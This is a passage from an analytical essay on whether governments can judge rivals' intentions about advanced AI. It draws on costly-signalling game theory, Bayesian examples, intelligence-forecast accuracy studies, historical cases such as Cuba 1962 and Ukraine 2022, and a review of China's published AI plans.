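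His reasons don't favour assuming the worst, either. If peaceful governments may pose as dangerous ones and plans can change, outsiders can no more be confident that a rival is hostile than that it is benign. Some offensive realists, the theorists on his side of the debate, nevertheless hold that a state must act as though its rivals were certainly hostile. That conclusion needs a further premise about how bad it would be to trust wrongly compared with competing needlessly.

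Rosato also holds that observable evidence reduces uncertainty only marginally at best. This is a stronger claim, and a Bayesian may really disagree with it. Nearly all evidence fits both benign and hostile plans, so its value depends on how much more likely it is under one than under the other. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival government is restrained rather than aggressive. She then finds three independent clues, each one and a half times as likely to come from a restrained government as from an aggressive one. She should raise her estimate to about 77 per cent.

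The best reason to share Rosato's doubt about combining clues is that the clues may not be independent. An aggressive government that decides to look restrained will arrange its speeches, published doctrine and diplomacy to match. Three clues that follow from one decision are worth little more than a single clue, which would take the analyst only to 60 per cent.

### How a costly signal changes beliefs

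A costly signal is an action that tells others about a government's type because some types would lose too much by taking it. In an invented example, officials think it 50 per cent likely that a rival is restrained. They believe that 80 per cent of restrained governments would open their largest data centres to foreign inspectors, and that 40 per cent of aggressive ones would. The rival then opens its own. Out of 100 such rivals, 50 would be restrained, of which 40 would admit inspectors, and 50 would be aggressive, of which 20 would. So 40 of the 60 that admit inspectors are restrained, and the officials should now think it two thirds likely that this rival is restrained. If it had refused, their estimate should have fallen to 25 per cent, because only 10 of the 40 that refuse are restrained.

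The two-thirds figure depends entirely on the gap between 80 and 40 per cent. Kydd explains such a gap with a game that Yoder and Haynes later tested in a laboratory (*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, 2020). Each side either cooperates or tries to take advantage, which with AI would mean holding back or sprinting. Restrained and aggressive governments value the outcomes differently.

| Result for a government | Value if it is restrained | Value if it is aggressive |
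|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It sprints and the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both sides sprint | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back and the other sprints | −1 | −1 |

The two rivals play twice, and each sees the other's first move before choosing its second. Suppose both rounds matter equally and each rival thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is restrained.

A restrained government that holds back in the first round can expect 0 from that round and 0.67 from the second, when it cooperates with any partner that also held back. If it sprints, it gets 0.33 and nobody trusts it afterwards, so it chooses to hold back. An aggressive government can expect 0.67 if it sprints at once. If it pretends to be restrained, it loses 0.33 in the first round and gains 0.67 by cheating in the second, for a total of 0.33. It therefore sprints at once, and its choice reveals its type.

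If the first round matters only 0.4 times as much as the second, sprinting at once is worth 0.27 to the aggressive government and pretending to be restrained is worth 0.53, so it pretends. If the first round matters three times as much as the second, even the restrained government does better by sprinting. The signal works only when the first round matters between two thirds and two times as much as the second.

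This is the Goldilocks problem, and Kydd proved that a middle range always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. But the range can be very narrow. With the values in the table and only a 10 per cent chance that the other side is restrained, the stakes in the first round must be 20 to 25 per cent of those in the second. If the stakes grew in proportion to time, governments planning a one-year limit would have to begin with a trial of about two and a half to three months. Few governments could judge the stakes and each other's fears that precisely.

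Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play the game for small sums of money. The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Restrained players made up less than 60 per cent of those who cooperated when the first round mattered least, and nearly 85 per cent when it mattered most. But the effects were much smaller than the theory predicted. When players had only a one-in-three chance of facing a restrained partner, pairs of restrained players still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, but they knew the exact odds and payoffs, and the experimenters had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, so governments might well do worse.

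People also disagree about what a signal means. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) criticises the usual assumption that a costly signal's meaning is obvious to observers, and draws on research into how people resist evidence they don't want to believe. If an official thinks 75 per cent of aggressive governments would admit inspectors, instead of 40, the same inspections will raise the official's confidence that the rival is not aggressive only from 50 to about 52 per cent.

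Signals of restraint have further weaknesses that threats do not share. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a rising state may cooperate because others constrain it, so its conduct now may not predict what it will do once it is stronger. A rising state's threats are more believable because it will become more willing to fight as it grows. Reassuring others also tends to make even an honest government more vulnerable, whereas a highly resolved government can often make a threat without making itself worse off. Observers also may not know which issue an action is about.

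A rival that matched a limit while it was short of chips would have revealed little about its intentions, because it might not have been able to race ahead anyway. Two of Rosato's own cases are similar. As Irfan notes, Rosato attributes British restraint towards the United States around 1900, and Soviet restraint in the late 1980s, to a shortage of resources, not trust.

### Promises made before a decisive advantage

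In Kydd's game, an aggressive government reveals its intentions because it can gain something immediately. It would have much more reason to wait if it could gain a decisive strategic advantage later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models a case in which the United States is on course to gain such an advantage from AI, and an adversary must decide whether to start a preventive war first. The United States wants to convince the adversary that it would not use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival.

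The adversary doesn't know whether the United States is restrained or aggressive. Only an aggressive United States would gain by exploiting its advantage. The United States first makes a costly commitment. The adversary then attacks or waits, and if it waits, the United States gets the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays it | Example | Can it hold back an aggressive government? |
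|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as the gain from exploitation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow their rules | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the payment by keeping its promise | Assets held in escrow by a third party | Yes, on the same condition as tying hands |

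In the basic versions of all four models, there is no stable outcome in which a restrained United States sends a signal and an aggressive one doesn't. For example, suppose that each side would lose 10 in a war and that an aggressive United States would gain 50 from exploitation. A restrained United States makes a public pledge and would lose 20 by breaking it. An aggressive one can make the same pledge, avoid the war, break its word and come out 30 ahead. If it made no pledge, the adversary would attack and it would lose 10.

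Raising the penalty for breaking the pledge to 60 doesn't make the pledge more informative. An aggressive United States would lose 10 by breaking the pledge, so it would keep it and get 0, which is still better than a war. Avoiding the war is worth at least as much to an aggressive government as to a restrained one, because the aggressive government can do whatever the restrained one does, or exploit its advantage if that is worth more. Both types therefore make the pledge, and an adversary that initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the United States was aggressive has no reason to change that estimate.

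But the adversary is now safe without having learned anything about American preferences, since neither type would break its pledge if doing so meant losing 60. Rosato's doubts about reading intentions matter much less here, because the arrangement depends on the adversary knowing roughly how much the United States would gain from exploitation and lose by breaking its pledge.

Patell and Guest find an exception in which a signal does separate the types. It requires an aggressive United States that would rather fight now than gain the advantage and leave it unused, perhaps because it fears the adversary would catch up. Suppose this United States would lose 15 by leaving the advantage unused and still lose 10 by going to war, and the penalty for breaking the pledge is 70. If it made the pledge, it would lose 20 overall by breaking it or 15 by keeping it. It would do better to fight without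 pledging and lose 10, so only a restrained United States makes the pledge, which therefore reveals its type.

The exception works for tying hands and for reducible costs. It fails for sunk and installment costs, because any such cost high enough to deter the aggressive type would also deter the restrained type. Even where it works, it identifies only a government so afraid of being overtaken that it would accept a war rather than hold back. It would not identify an opportunistic government that is happy to wait.

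A promise is then credible only if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Foreign governments might be unable to punish a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. They accept that this is far outside current policy, and that assets worth a great deal today might seem trivial to a country made much richer by advanced AI.

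A government could also remove its option of exploitation altogether, for example by building only AI systems that can't or won't help with it. Other governments would then have to check that this is true of the systems they know about, and that there are no others in secret data centres.

The role of private companies makes signals even harder to read. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that not all signals are intentional and that companies may weigh costs differently from governments. A laboratory might slow its training because it ran short of money, and foreign officials could mistake this for government policy. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

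### What happens if a restrained government becomes aggressive

The analysis so far has assumed that each government has a fixed type. Patell and Guest drop this assumption to study what they call the type shift problem. Elections and appointments bring in new decision-makers, and existing ones may want different things once domination is within reach. Other states might especially expect existing decision-makers to change, since nobody in government has experience of so much power.

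In the model, the adversary believes that the United States is restrained today but has some chance, *p*, of becoming aggressive before it gains the advantage. Let *c* be the adversary's loss from a preventive war and *V* its loss from exploitation. War brings a certain loss of *c*, while waiting brings an average loss of *p* × *V*. The adversary therefore refrains from war only if *p* is at most *c*/*V*. If the loss is 10 from war and 100 from exploitation, the limit is 10 per cent.

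A small chance of change each year adds up. If it is 3 per cent, the chance that a restrained government is still restrained after three years is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91.3 per cent. The chance of a shift is therefore 8.7 per cent after three years, and it rises to 14.1 per cent after five. The adversary would tolerate a wait of three years but not five, because the risk would pass its limit after about three and a half.

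| Chance of a shift each year | After two years | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 41.0% |

These figures assume that the adversary is certain the United States is restrained at the start. If it is only 95 per cent certain, the chance that it will face an aggressive government after three years rises from 8.7 to 13.3 per cent, which is over the limit. But the adversary may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States will be the one to get it. If it gives each a 50 per cent chance, it could consider the United States 40 per cent likely to become aggressive and still face only a 10 per cent chance of exploitation (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). Patell and Guest think such doubts are realistic, which makes them more hopeful about restraint than their basic models suggest.

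The derivation has a gap, however. It starts from the stable outcome in which both types make the pledge, and that outcome exists only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking the pledge as it would gain from exploitation. If it would lose 60 and gain 50, an aggressive United States keeps the pledge. A restrained United States that turned aggressive would face the same loss and would keep the pledge too. The shift endangers the adversary only if the new government would gain more than 60 from exploitation.

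So *p* should be the chance that the government comes to gain more from exploitation than it would lose by breaking the commitment. This may be much smaller than the chance that its preferences change. Suppose a government has a 3 per cent chance each year of turning aggressive, but only one in four such governments would value exploitation at more than 60. The chance of a dangerous change is then 0.75 per cent a year. Over five years that comes to 3.7 per cent, which is well within the limit, instead of 14.1 per cent.

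Under the same correction, a larger danger is that the penalty for breaking the pledge might fall. Suppose it drops from 60 to 40 because a United States with a decisive advantage no longer cares about its reputation. An aggressive government would then gain 10 by breaking the pledge, whether it had turned aggressive recently or been aggressive all along. The adversary could never tell from the pledge which type it was facing, so if it began with a 50 per cent belief that the government was aggressive, it now faces a 50 per cent chance of exploitation, five times the limit. In this model, then, it matters more whether the pledge will still bind a much stronger government than whether that government's preferences will last.

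A rival's conduct can also change while its goals stay the same. In an exchange about whether China's aims are stable (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026, in *Correspondence*), one side argues that Beijing has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have not changed. An analyst who watched only for a change of goals would miss this shift.

### Where could a rate of change come from?

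An intention that may change can still have a well-founded probability if someone can estimate how often such intentions change. Anyone who argues that a rival's intentions are deeply uncertain because they may change must therefore also claim that nobody has a sound basis for estimating that rate.

For ordinary changes of policy, an analyst has something to work with. Historians can count how often major powers change leaders, and how often new leaders drop their predecessors' restraint towards a rival. If a country changed leaders every six years on average, and one new leader in five made such a turn, the rate would be about 3.3 per cent a year. (Both figures are invented.)

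However, the risk would vary from year to year. If Washington began a two-year limit in December 2026, the limit would end about a month before the next presidential inauguration. Chinese officials would have to consider whether the current president might change course, and with a three-year limit they would also have to consider whether the next one might. This is a reason to prefer short, renewable limits, and it doesn't depend on knowing the precise rate.

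Rosato's cases show how much a count of turns to conquest depends on the year it ends. Between 1919 and 1930, neither Germany nor Japan turned to conquest. By 1933 Japan had seized Manchuria and Hitler was in power in Germany. Extending the count by those three years raises the total for the two countries from zero to two. The cases also aren't a representative sample, because Rosato chose ones in which other scholars saw trust.

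Cases that resemble a government with a decisive advantage from AI are much harder to find. The closest may be the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union, but four years without aggression are weak evidence about the yearly risk. Even if the chance of a turn to aggression had been 20 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would have been 41 per cent. The United States also had few bombs at first, and far less power than some strategists expect from superintelligence.

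An analyst might therefore put the yearly chance of a shift anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent, which gives a 2 to 19 per cent chance over two years. If the adversary can tolerate no more than 10 per cent, it can't tell from this range whether to wait, and defenders of the deep-uncertainty view are right that the evidence can't settle the matter. If its losses from war would be 50 instead of 10, which is easy to imagine between nuclear powers, it can tolerate a 50 per cent chance and could wait six years even at the highest yearly rate.

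## How accurate have estimates of rivals' intentions been?

Rosato's doubts about reading intentions are theoretical, and so are most of the replies to him. But intelligence analysts have for decades forecast what governments will do, and researchers have checked several thousand of these forecasts against events. If the evidence about governments is good enough to support estimates, the forecasts should be more accurate than guesses.

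### How to score a probability

We can learn very little about an analyst's accuracy from one forecast. If she gives a coup a 30 per cent chance and it happens, she may have been wrong or merely unlucky. With many forecasts, we can check her calibration, which is good if events happen as often as she says they will. For example, about 30 per cent of the events she gives a 30 per cent chance should happen. We can also check her discrimination, which is good if she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

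The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

Suppose three analysts assess the same ten events, and three of the events happen.

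| Analyst | Forecasts | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% for all ten events | Perfect | None | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% for five events, of which three happen; 0% for the other five | Perfect | Some | 0.12 |
| Cara | 60% for the three events that happen; 40% for the seven that don't | Poor | Perfect | 0.16 |

Ann knows only how often such events happen. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but she couldn't tell a government which rival to worry about. Discrimination is therefore a better test than calibration of whether analysts know anything about particular governments.

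### What the large studies found

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts put numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and two outside experts later worked out what had happened.

The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination improved on that score by 0.182, and their calibration errors worsened it by 0.016. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases.

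The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they estimated, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policy. If analysts were inventing their precision, I would expect overconfidence instead.

The study left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. It also left out forecasts with words like "could" that nobody had turned into a number. Mandel and Barnes checked whether these omissions made the analysts look more accurate than they were. Counting the ambiguous outcomes as partly right or unknown raised the score to 0.090, and treating the vague forecasts as 50 per cent raised it to 0.097, both still good scores. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, drew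 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and scored the 2,013 whose wording could be translated into numbers. It again found good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

It is hard to say whether other countries' analysts do as well, because most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*). In the United States, Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, found that a market in which intelligence staff traded on future events was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. But they had to ask readers what probabilities the reports implied, and the readers' answers closely followed their own opinions, so the comparison may reflect the readers' accuracy as much as the reports'.

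A much larger study, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), tested whether the precision of probability estimates contains real information. It used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, in which 1,832 volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. The researchers rounded the volunteers' percentages to match the vaguer language that officials use, then scored them again.

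| How coarsely the researchers rounded | Average worsening of the Brier score |
|---|---|
| Two categories, as with "we judge that" | 31.4% |
| Three categories, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% |

Rounding the forecasters' exact numbers made them less accurate, so the exact numbers carried useful information. On the average question, it took about six categories to avoid a measurable loss of accuracy. The best forecasters lost far more accuracy, and rounding their answers into two categories made the score on a typical question more than twice as bad.

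Vague words can also mislead readers. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 per cent chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

These results are evidence that probabilities about world politics can be informative, even if Keynes was right that they have no scientific basis.

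### How far the scores apply to a rival's AI plans

Both studies included questions about governments' deliberate choices, but neither reports how many. One Canadian forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and one tournament topic was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. But the tournament also covered China's economic growth, which no government can simply decide. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), the public description of the Canadian data, lists each forecast's difficulty, importance and time frame, but not whether it concerned a deliberate choice. Analysts might be much worse at forecasting deliberate choices than the averages suggest, or they might be better.

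The forecasts were also short-term. In *Judging political judgment*, a reply to the first Canadian study, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out that 59 per cent of the study's forecasts covered less than six months and 96 per cent less than a year. In the tournament, volunteers made the average forecast 76 days before the question closed. Philip Tetlock's earlier research on political experts included many forecasts of five years or more, and the best forecasters explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76 per cent for the Canadian analysts. The shorter time frame is only part of the reason for the gap, because Tetlock's experts were anonymous, while the Canadians had to defend their work to their managers. The questions probably differed in difficulty too. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many were easy.

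The test question is also conditional. About 15 per cent of the judgments in the Canadian reports were conditional too, but the analysts didn't attach numbers to them and Mandel and Barnes didn't score them. Nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true, so a government that rejects the limit because its analysts expect exploitation will never find out whether they were right.

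Average scores are a particularly poor guide to rare disasters. Tetlock and Mellers point out that analysts whose only mistake was to miss World War III shouldn't expect public acclaim. Suppose two analysts each answer 100 questions about whether a war will start. One says 0 per cent every time, the other says 20 per cent, and one war breaks out. The first gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.046. The second did exaggerate how common wars are, but the score doesn't measure the harm done by missing one.

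So good evidence supports the estimation view for events a few months away. These studies don't settle the dispute for a great power's rare decisions over several years, so we have to look at individual cases. The cases below are famous, so they can't show how often analysts succeed, but they show what the successes and failures depended on.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union sharply increased its deliveries of weapons to Cuba. In a joint estimate on 19 September, American intelligence agencies concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They considered whether it might also install medium-range nuclear missiles, but thought this would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed sites for such missiles in Cuba.

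Sherman Kent, who headed the board that produced the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He said the analysts had no direct evidence of a decision to send the missiles. An internal inquiry later found that, among thousands of reports from observers in Cuba, eight could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of them should have caused alarm, but none had arrived by 19 September.

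Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on what they knew about Soviet leaders, who had been cautious in earlier crises. They expected the United States to react fiercely to missiles in Cuba and assumed that the Soviets expected this too. They were right about the American reaction, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had misjudged it. Kent wrote that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

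Part of this defence is sound. If analysts give a 10 per cent chance to each of ten events, one of them should happen on average, so a single surprise doesn't prove that they reason badly. Kent was also right that analysts shouldn't just list every possibility or always predict the worst. A list doesn't help a planner unless the analyst judges which possibilities are more likely, and an analyst who always predicts the worst will eventually be ignored or frighten the government into a bad policy.

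But Kent also thought analysts would probably be wrong whenever a government made a blunder that looked suicidal to them. This seems too fatalistic, because analysts could have treated a Soviet mistake as a possibility and given it more weight. John McCone, the director of the CIA, did suspect that missiles were on their way. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), a later review of Kent's defence, concludes that it isn't enough for analysts to be aware of mental traps.

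Moscow had already formed the intention by the time of the estimate and was hiding it. CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) traces the operation through the spring and summer of 1962. It also says that Khrushchev changed his mind about the probable American response while the missiles were arriving, so even a stolen copy of the plan would not have shown how long he would stick to it.

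The prospect of a ruinous response would keep a rival from exploiting a limit only if the rival expected that response. An adviser who used similar reasoning on the test question would be assuming that the rival does expect it.

### What Soviet officials said afterwards

Events proved the Cuban estimate wrong within a month. Beliefs about a war that never happened are much harder to check. After the Cold War, the Pentagon contractor BDM tried to check them by comparing what American officials had believed about Soviet nuclear plans with what Soviet officials now said about them. John Hines, who directed the study and had worked among American defence analysts, began interviewing Soviet generals, military analysts and weapons designers in 1990. His parallel doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), describes how he asked everyone the same questions where he could,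 saw them alone and went back to many of them over several years.

The American beliefs were partly right. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), which published the BDM study, reports that analysts correctly saw that Moscow wanted to avoid nuclear war and wanted more nuclear power than the United States had. It adds that they overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. In 1968 a Soviet defence ministry study found that the country couldn't win such a war even if it struck first. By one general's account, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he was asked to press a button during a 1972 exercise, and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise.

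Americans also misunderstood why the Soviet Union built so many missiles. Many took the number as evidence of an aggressive plan. BDM's interviewees said that the weapons industry had pushed through more missiles than the armed forces asked for, and had resisted cuts partly to protect jobs. If so, analysts had no hidden intention to find behind much of the build-up. Similarly, a rival's companies and local officials might build huge AI data centres for their own reasons, and foreign analysts might mistake them for preparations to sprint.

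Other Soviet intentions were conditional. Soviet leaders kept open the option of striking first if they saw the United States preparing a nuclear attack, a danger that American officials had come to play down. No spy could have learned in advance whether Moscow would strike, because the decision would have depended on what Soviet leaders saw in a crisis. American war plans included a similar option, so each side had some reason to fear the other.

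The interviews are imperfect evidence. Hines acknowledged that people forget, defend themselves and stay loyal to their old organisations, and he couldn't access the relevant archives for the years after 1963. The interviewees disagreed about whether an automatic system for launching missiles had ever gone into service. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, wasn't persuaded that industry had determined the size of the Soviet arsenal. Nor can anyone calculate a Brier score from the study, because it compared beliefs with recollections, not stated probabilities with events.

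The Canadian reports were underconfident, but Hines described the opposite among American analysts in the 1980s. He recalled that both hawks and doves refused to admit how ambiguous their evidence was, and attacked anyone who pointed it out. Hines himself overstated Moscow's readiness to attack with conventional forces while arguing against colleagues who thought it would use nuclear weapons almost casually. The Canadian scores may therefore be due in large part to the particular office that made the estimates, which wrote its probabilities down.

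### Leaders and intelligence services look at different evidence

A government can have good evidence about a rival's intentions and still ignore it. Yarhi-Milo (2013) examined how American officials judged Soviet intentions under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term, and how British officials judged Nazi Germany's before the Second World War. Her article, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She compared three explanations of what observers pay attention to:

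- The behaviour thesis holds that they look for costly actions, such as withdrawing troops from a foreign war.
- The capabilities thesis holds that they look at the rival's armed forces, especially at large changes in them.
- Her own selective attention thesis holds that it depends on who is looking. Leaders rely on their existing theories and on vivid impressions, particularly from personal meetings, while intelligence services rely on the military inventories they spend their time counting.

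The records strongly supported the selective attention thesis and gave mixed support to the others. This finding fits poorly with models of costly signals, which assume that the other side notices the signal. A president might remember a rival's warmth at a summit but pay little attention to the inspectors the rival has just admitted.

Yarhi-Milo didn't examine whether the judgments were correct, but either habit can mislead. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and came away believing Hitler would keep his word. Meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev also made Reagan more trusting, with much better reason. Counting weapons was misleading in the Soviet case if Hines's interviewees were right about why the factories built them. An intelligence service that spends years counting a rival's chips could make a similar mistake.

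### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

In the autumn of 2021, Russia gathered troops near Ukraine for the second time that year. The CIA's director flew to Moscow in November to warn against an invasion. In early December, American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in 2022. Britain shared the American view, and in January it accused Moscow of planning to install a friendly leader in Kyiv. Russia invaded on 24 February.

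Other governments knew about the troops but doubted that they would attack. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, complained in late January that foreign warnings were causing panic. In March, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that the Americans had been right. French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost, but as with Cuba, the analysts concluded too quickly that nobody would carry out a plan they correctly saw as a blunder.

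Russia was hiding a plan to invade Ukraine, but it isn't clear when Vladimir Putin made the final decision. On 11 February, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned that an invasion could begin at any time but said he was not claiming that Putin had finally decided. A week later, President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had. The earlier warnings were therefore good estimates of a choice that Putin may not yet have made. This is strong evidence that people can sometimes usefully estimate an unsettled intention.

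American officials judged Russia's intention to invade Ukraine better than its ability to succeed, since they feared that Kyiv would fall within days. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* contrasts the warning about Ukraine with Washington's failure to foresee how quickly the Afghan government would collapse in 2021. The best warnings about Ukraine came only in the last few months before the invasion, when Russia had to assemble a huge army in the open. Preparing to exploit a limit on AI training might require much less activity that others could see, especially if the rival already had the data centres.

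### Forecasts of Chinese and American AI policy

Ideally, we would test the two views on forecasts about AI policy itself, but too few have resolved for a proper test, partly because they can take years. A forecast made in January 2025 that Beijing would keep to a policy for two years can't be confirmed until January 2027.

Forecasts over shorter periods can be checked. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. By July, Nvidia said Washington had promised to grant the licences. A forecaster who gave a probability of such a reversal in April could have been scored within months. But a handful of such scores would be weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave an 80 per cent chance to each of ten independent events, six or fewer would happen about one time in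 eight. Questions about export controls also aren't independent, since one trade deal can change the answers to several of them.

Questions about agreements have the same weakness as those about wars. Someone who predicts every month that Washington and Beijing won't agree to limit AI training will score very well until the month they do. Forecasts about national AGI projects are even harder to score, because a government might keep a project secret and the judges would wrongly record that it didn't exist. Some official judgments may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. American intelligence agencies have said that China aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, but the outcome may not show whether they were right, since China could have that aim and fail, or take the lead without having planned to.

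Governments could build a better record of forecasts by asking about smaller steps that they actually plan to take. Before announcing a new chip rule or a six-month limit, officials could have analysts write down how likely the rival is to retaliate, copy the measure or do nothing. Once the measure took effect, officials could score the forecasts and see whether the analysts understood how the rival responds to restraint.

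## What do China's doctrine and conduct show about its aims for advanced AI?

Nobody has scored enough forecasts of China's AI policy to show whether outsiders can predict it, so analysts have to judge Beijing's aims from what it publishes and does. The government has published national AI plans since 2017, state institutes describe their research openly, and outsiders can roughly estimate spending and chips. Yet people who know this material well disagree about whether China is trying to build AGI before the United States does.

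### Three things China might be trying to do

Most of their answers fit one of these hypotheses:

- Racing: China's leaders want AGI first, for strategic dominance, and put this ahead of other uses of chips and money.
- Adoption: they mainly want AI used throughout the economy, and fund AGI research as one bet among many.
- Following: they want to stay close behind the best American models at low cost, and to keep the ability to race later.

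A racing government would almost certainly exploit a two-year American limit on training. An adoption government would probably keep to its existing schedule, which doesn't count as exploiting the limit. A following government may not have decided, and it might have been waiting for such an opening.

If analysts give a rough number for how much more likely each document or action is under one hypothesis than under another, other people can see exactly where they disagree.

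### National plans from 2017 to 2025

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, gives its goal for 2030 as making China "the world's primary AI innovation center". The State Council also wanted a "first-mover advantage". These aims are about as likely under adoption as under racing, because any ambitious government might want to lead in an important technology. The plan's numerical targets were for the size of the industry, with the core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that China's "core smart economy industries" were already worth at least that much. If the two categories match, China met the target about four years early without building AGI.

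In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, a body of 24 senior Communist Party leaders, announced that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". In the same sentence, it called for attention to preventing risks. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* describes this as the first time a Politburo readout had promoted general AI. Within weeks, Beijing's city government announced plans to pool chips and data for companies building large models, and called their need for computing power "urgent".

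The national follow-up was more modest. The newsletter ChinaTalk covered it in early 2025 in an imagined debate between a believer and a sceptic. A couple of months after the announcement, an article in the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, explained general AI as systems that can do several kinds of task. The industry ministry then funded "AGI" projects that aimed for data centres of just 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry grouped AGI with humanoid robots and the Metaverse. The Politburo's sentence alone might be twice as likely to come from a government racing to build advanced AI as from one focused on adopting AI, but the small projects that followed roughly cancel out that evidence.

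Both sides of the debate quote the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. In *China's AI Strategy* (American Enterprise Institute), Rinehart (2025) cites the state television headline, which urged an "application-oriented approach", and concludes that China's race is to spread AI through its economy as quickly as possible. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025) cites Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and treats the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI. Both quotations are accurate, so they can't settle whether China is mainly pursuing AGI or economic adoption.

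The government issued two more plans that summer. The first, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". This is easy to say, and a government with any of the three aims would say it. The second, "AI Plus", is China's main programme for promoting the use of AI. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, lists six areas of application, from manufacturing to automated research and development. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, summarises the programme's goal as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030.

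A flagship programme with deadlines for using AI is perhaps twice as likely if China aims to adopt AI or follow the leaders as it is if China is racing. The Jamestown Foundation disagrees because it thinks deployment and frontier research support each other. Deployment brings in money and political support, so a racing government would want it too. That is a good argument where chips are plentiful, but they are scarce in China, and a chip running factory software can't also help train a frontier model.

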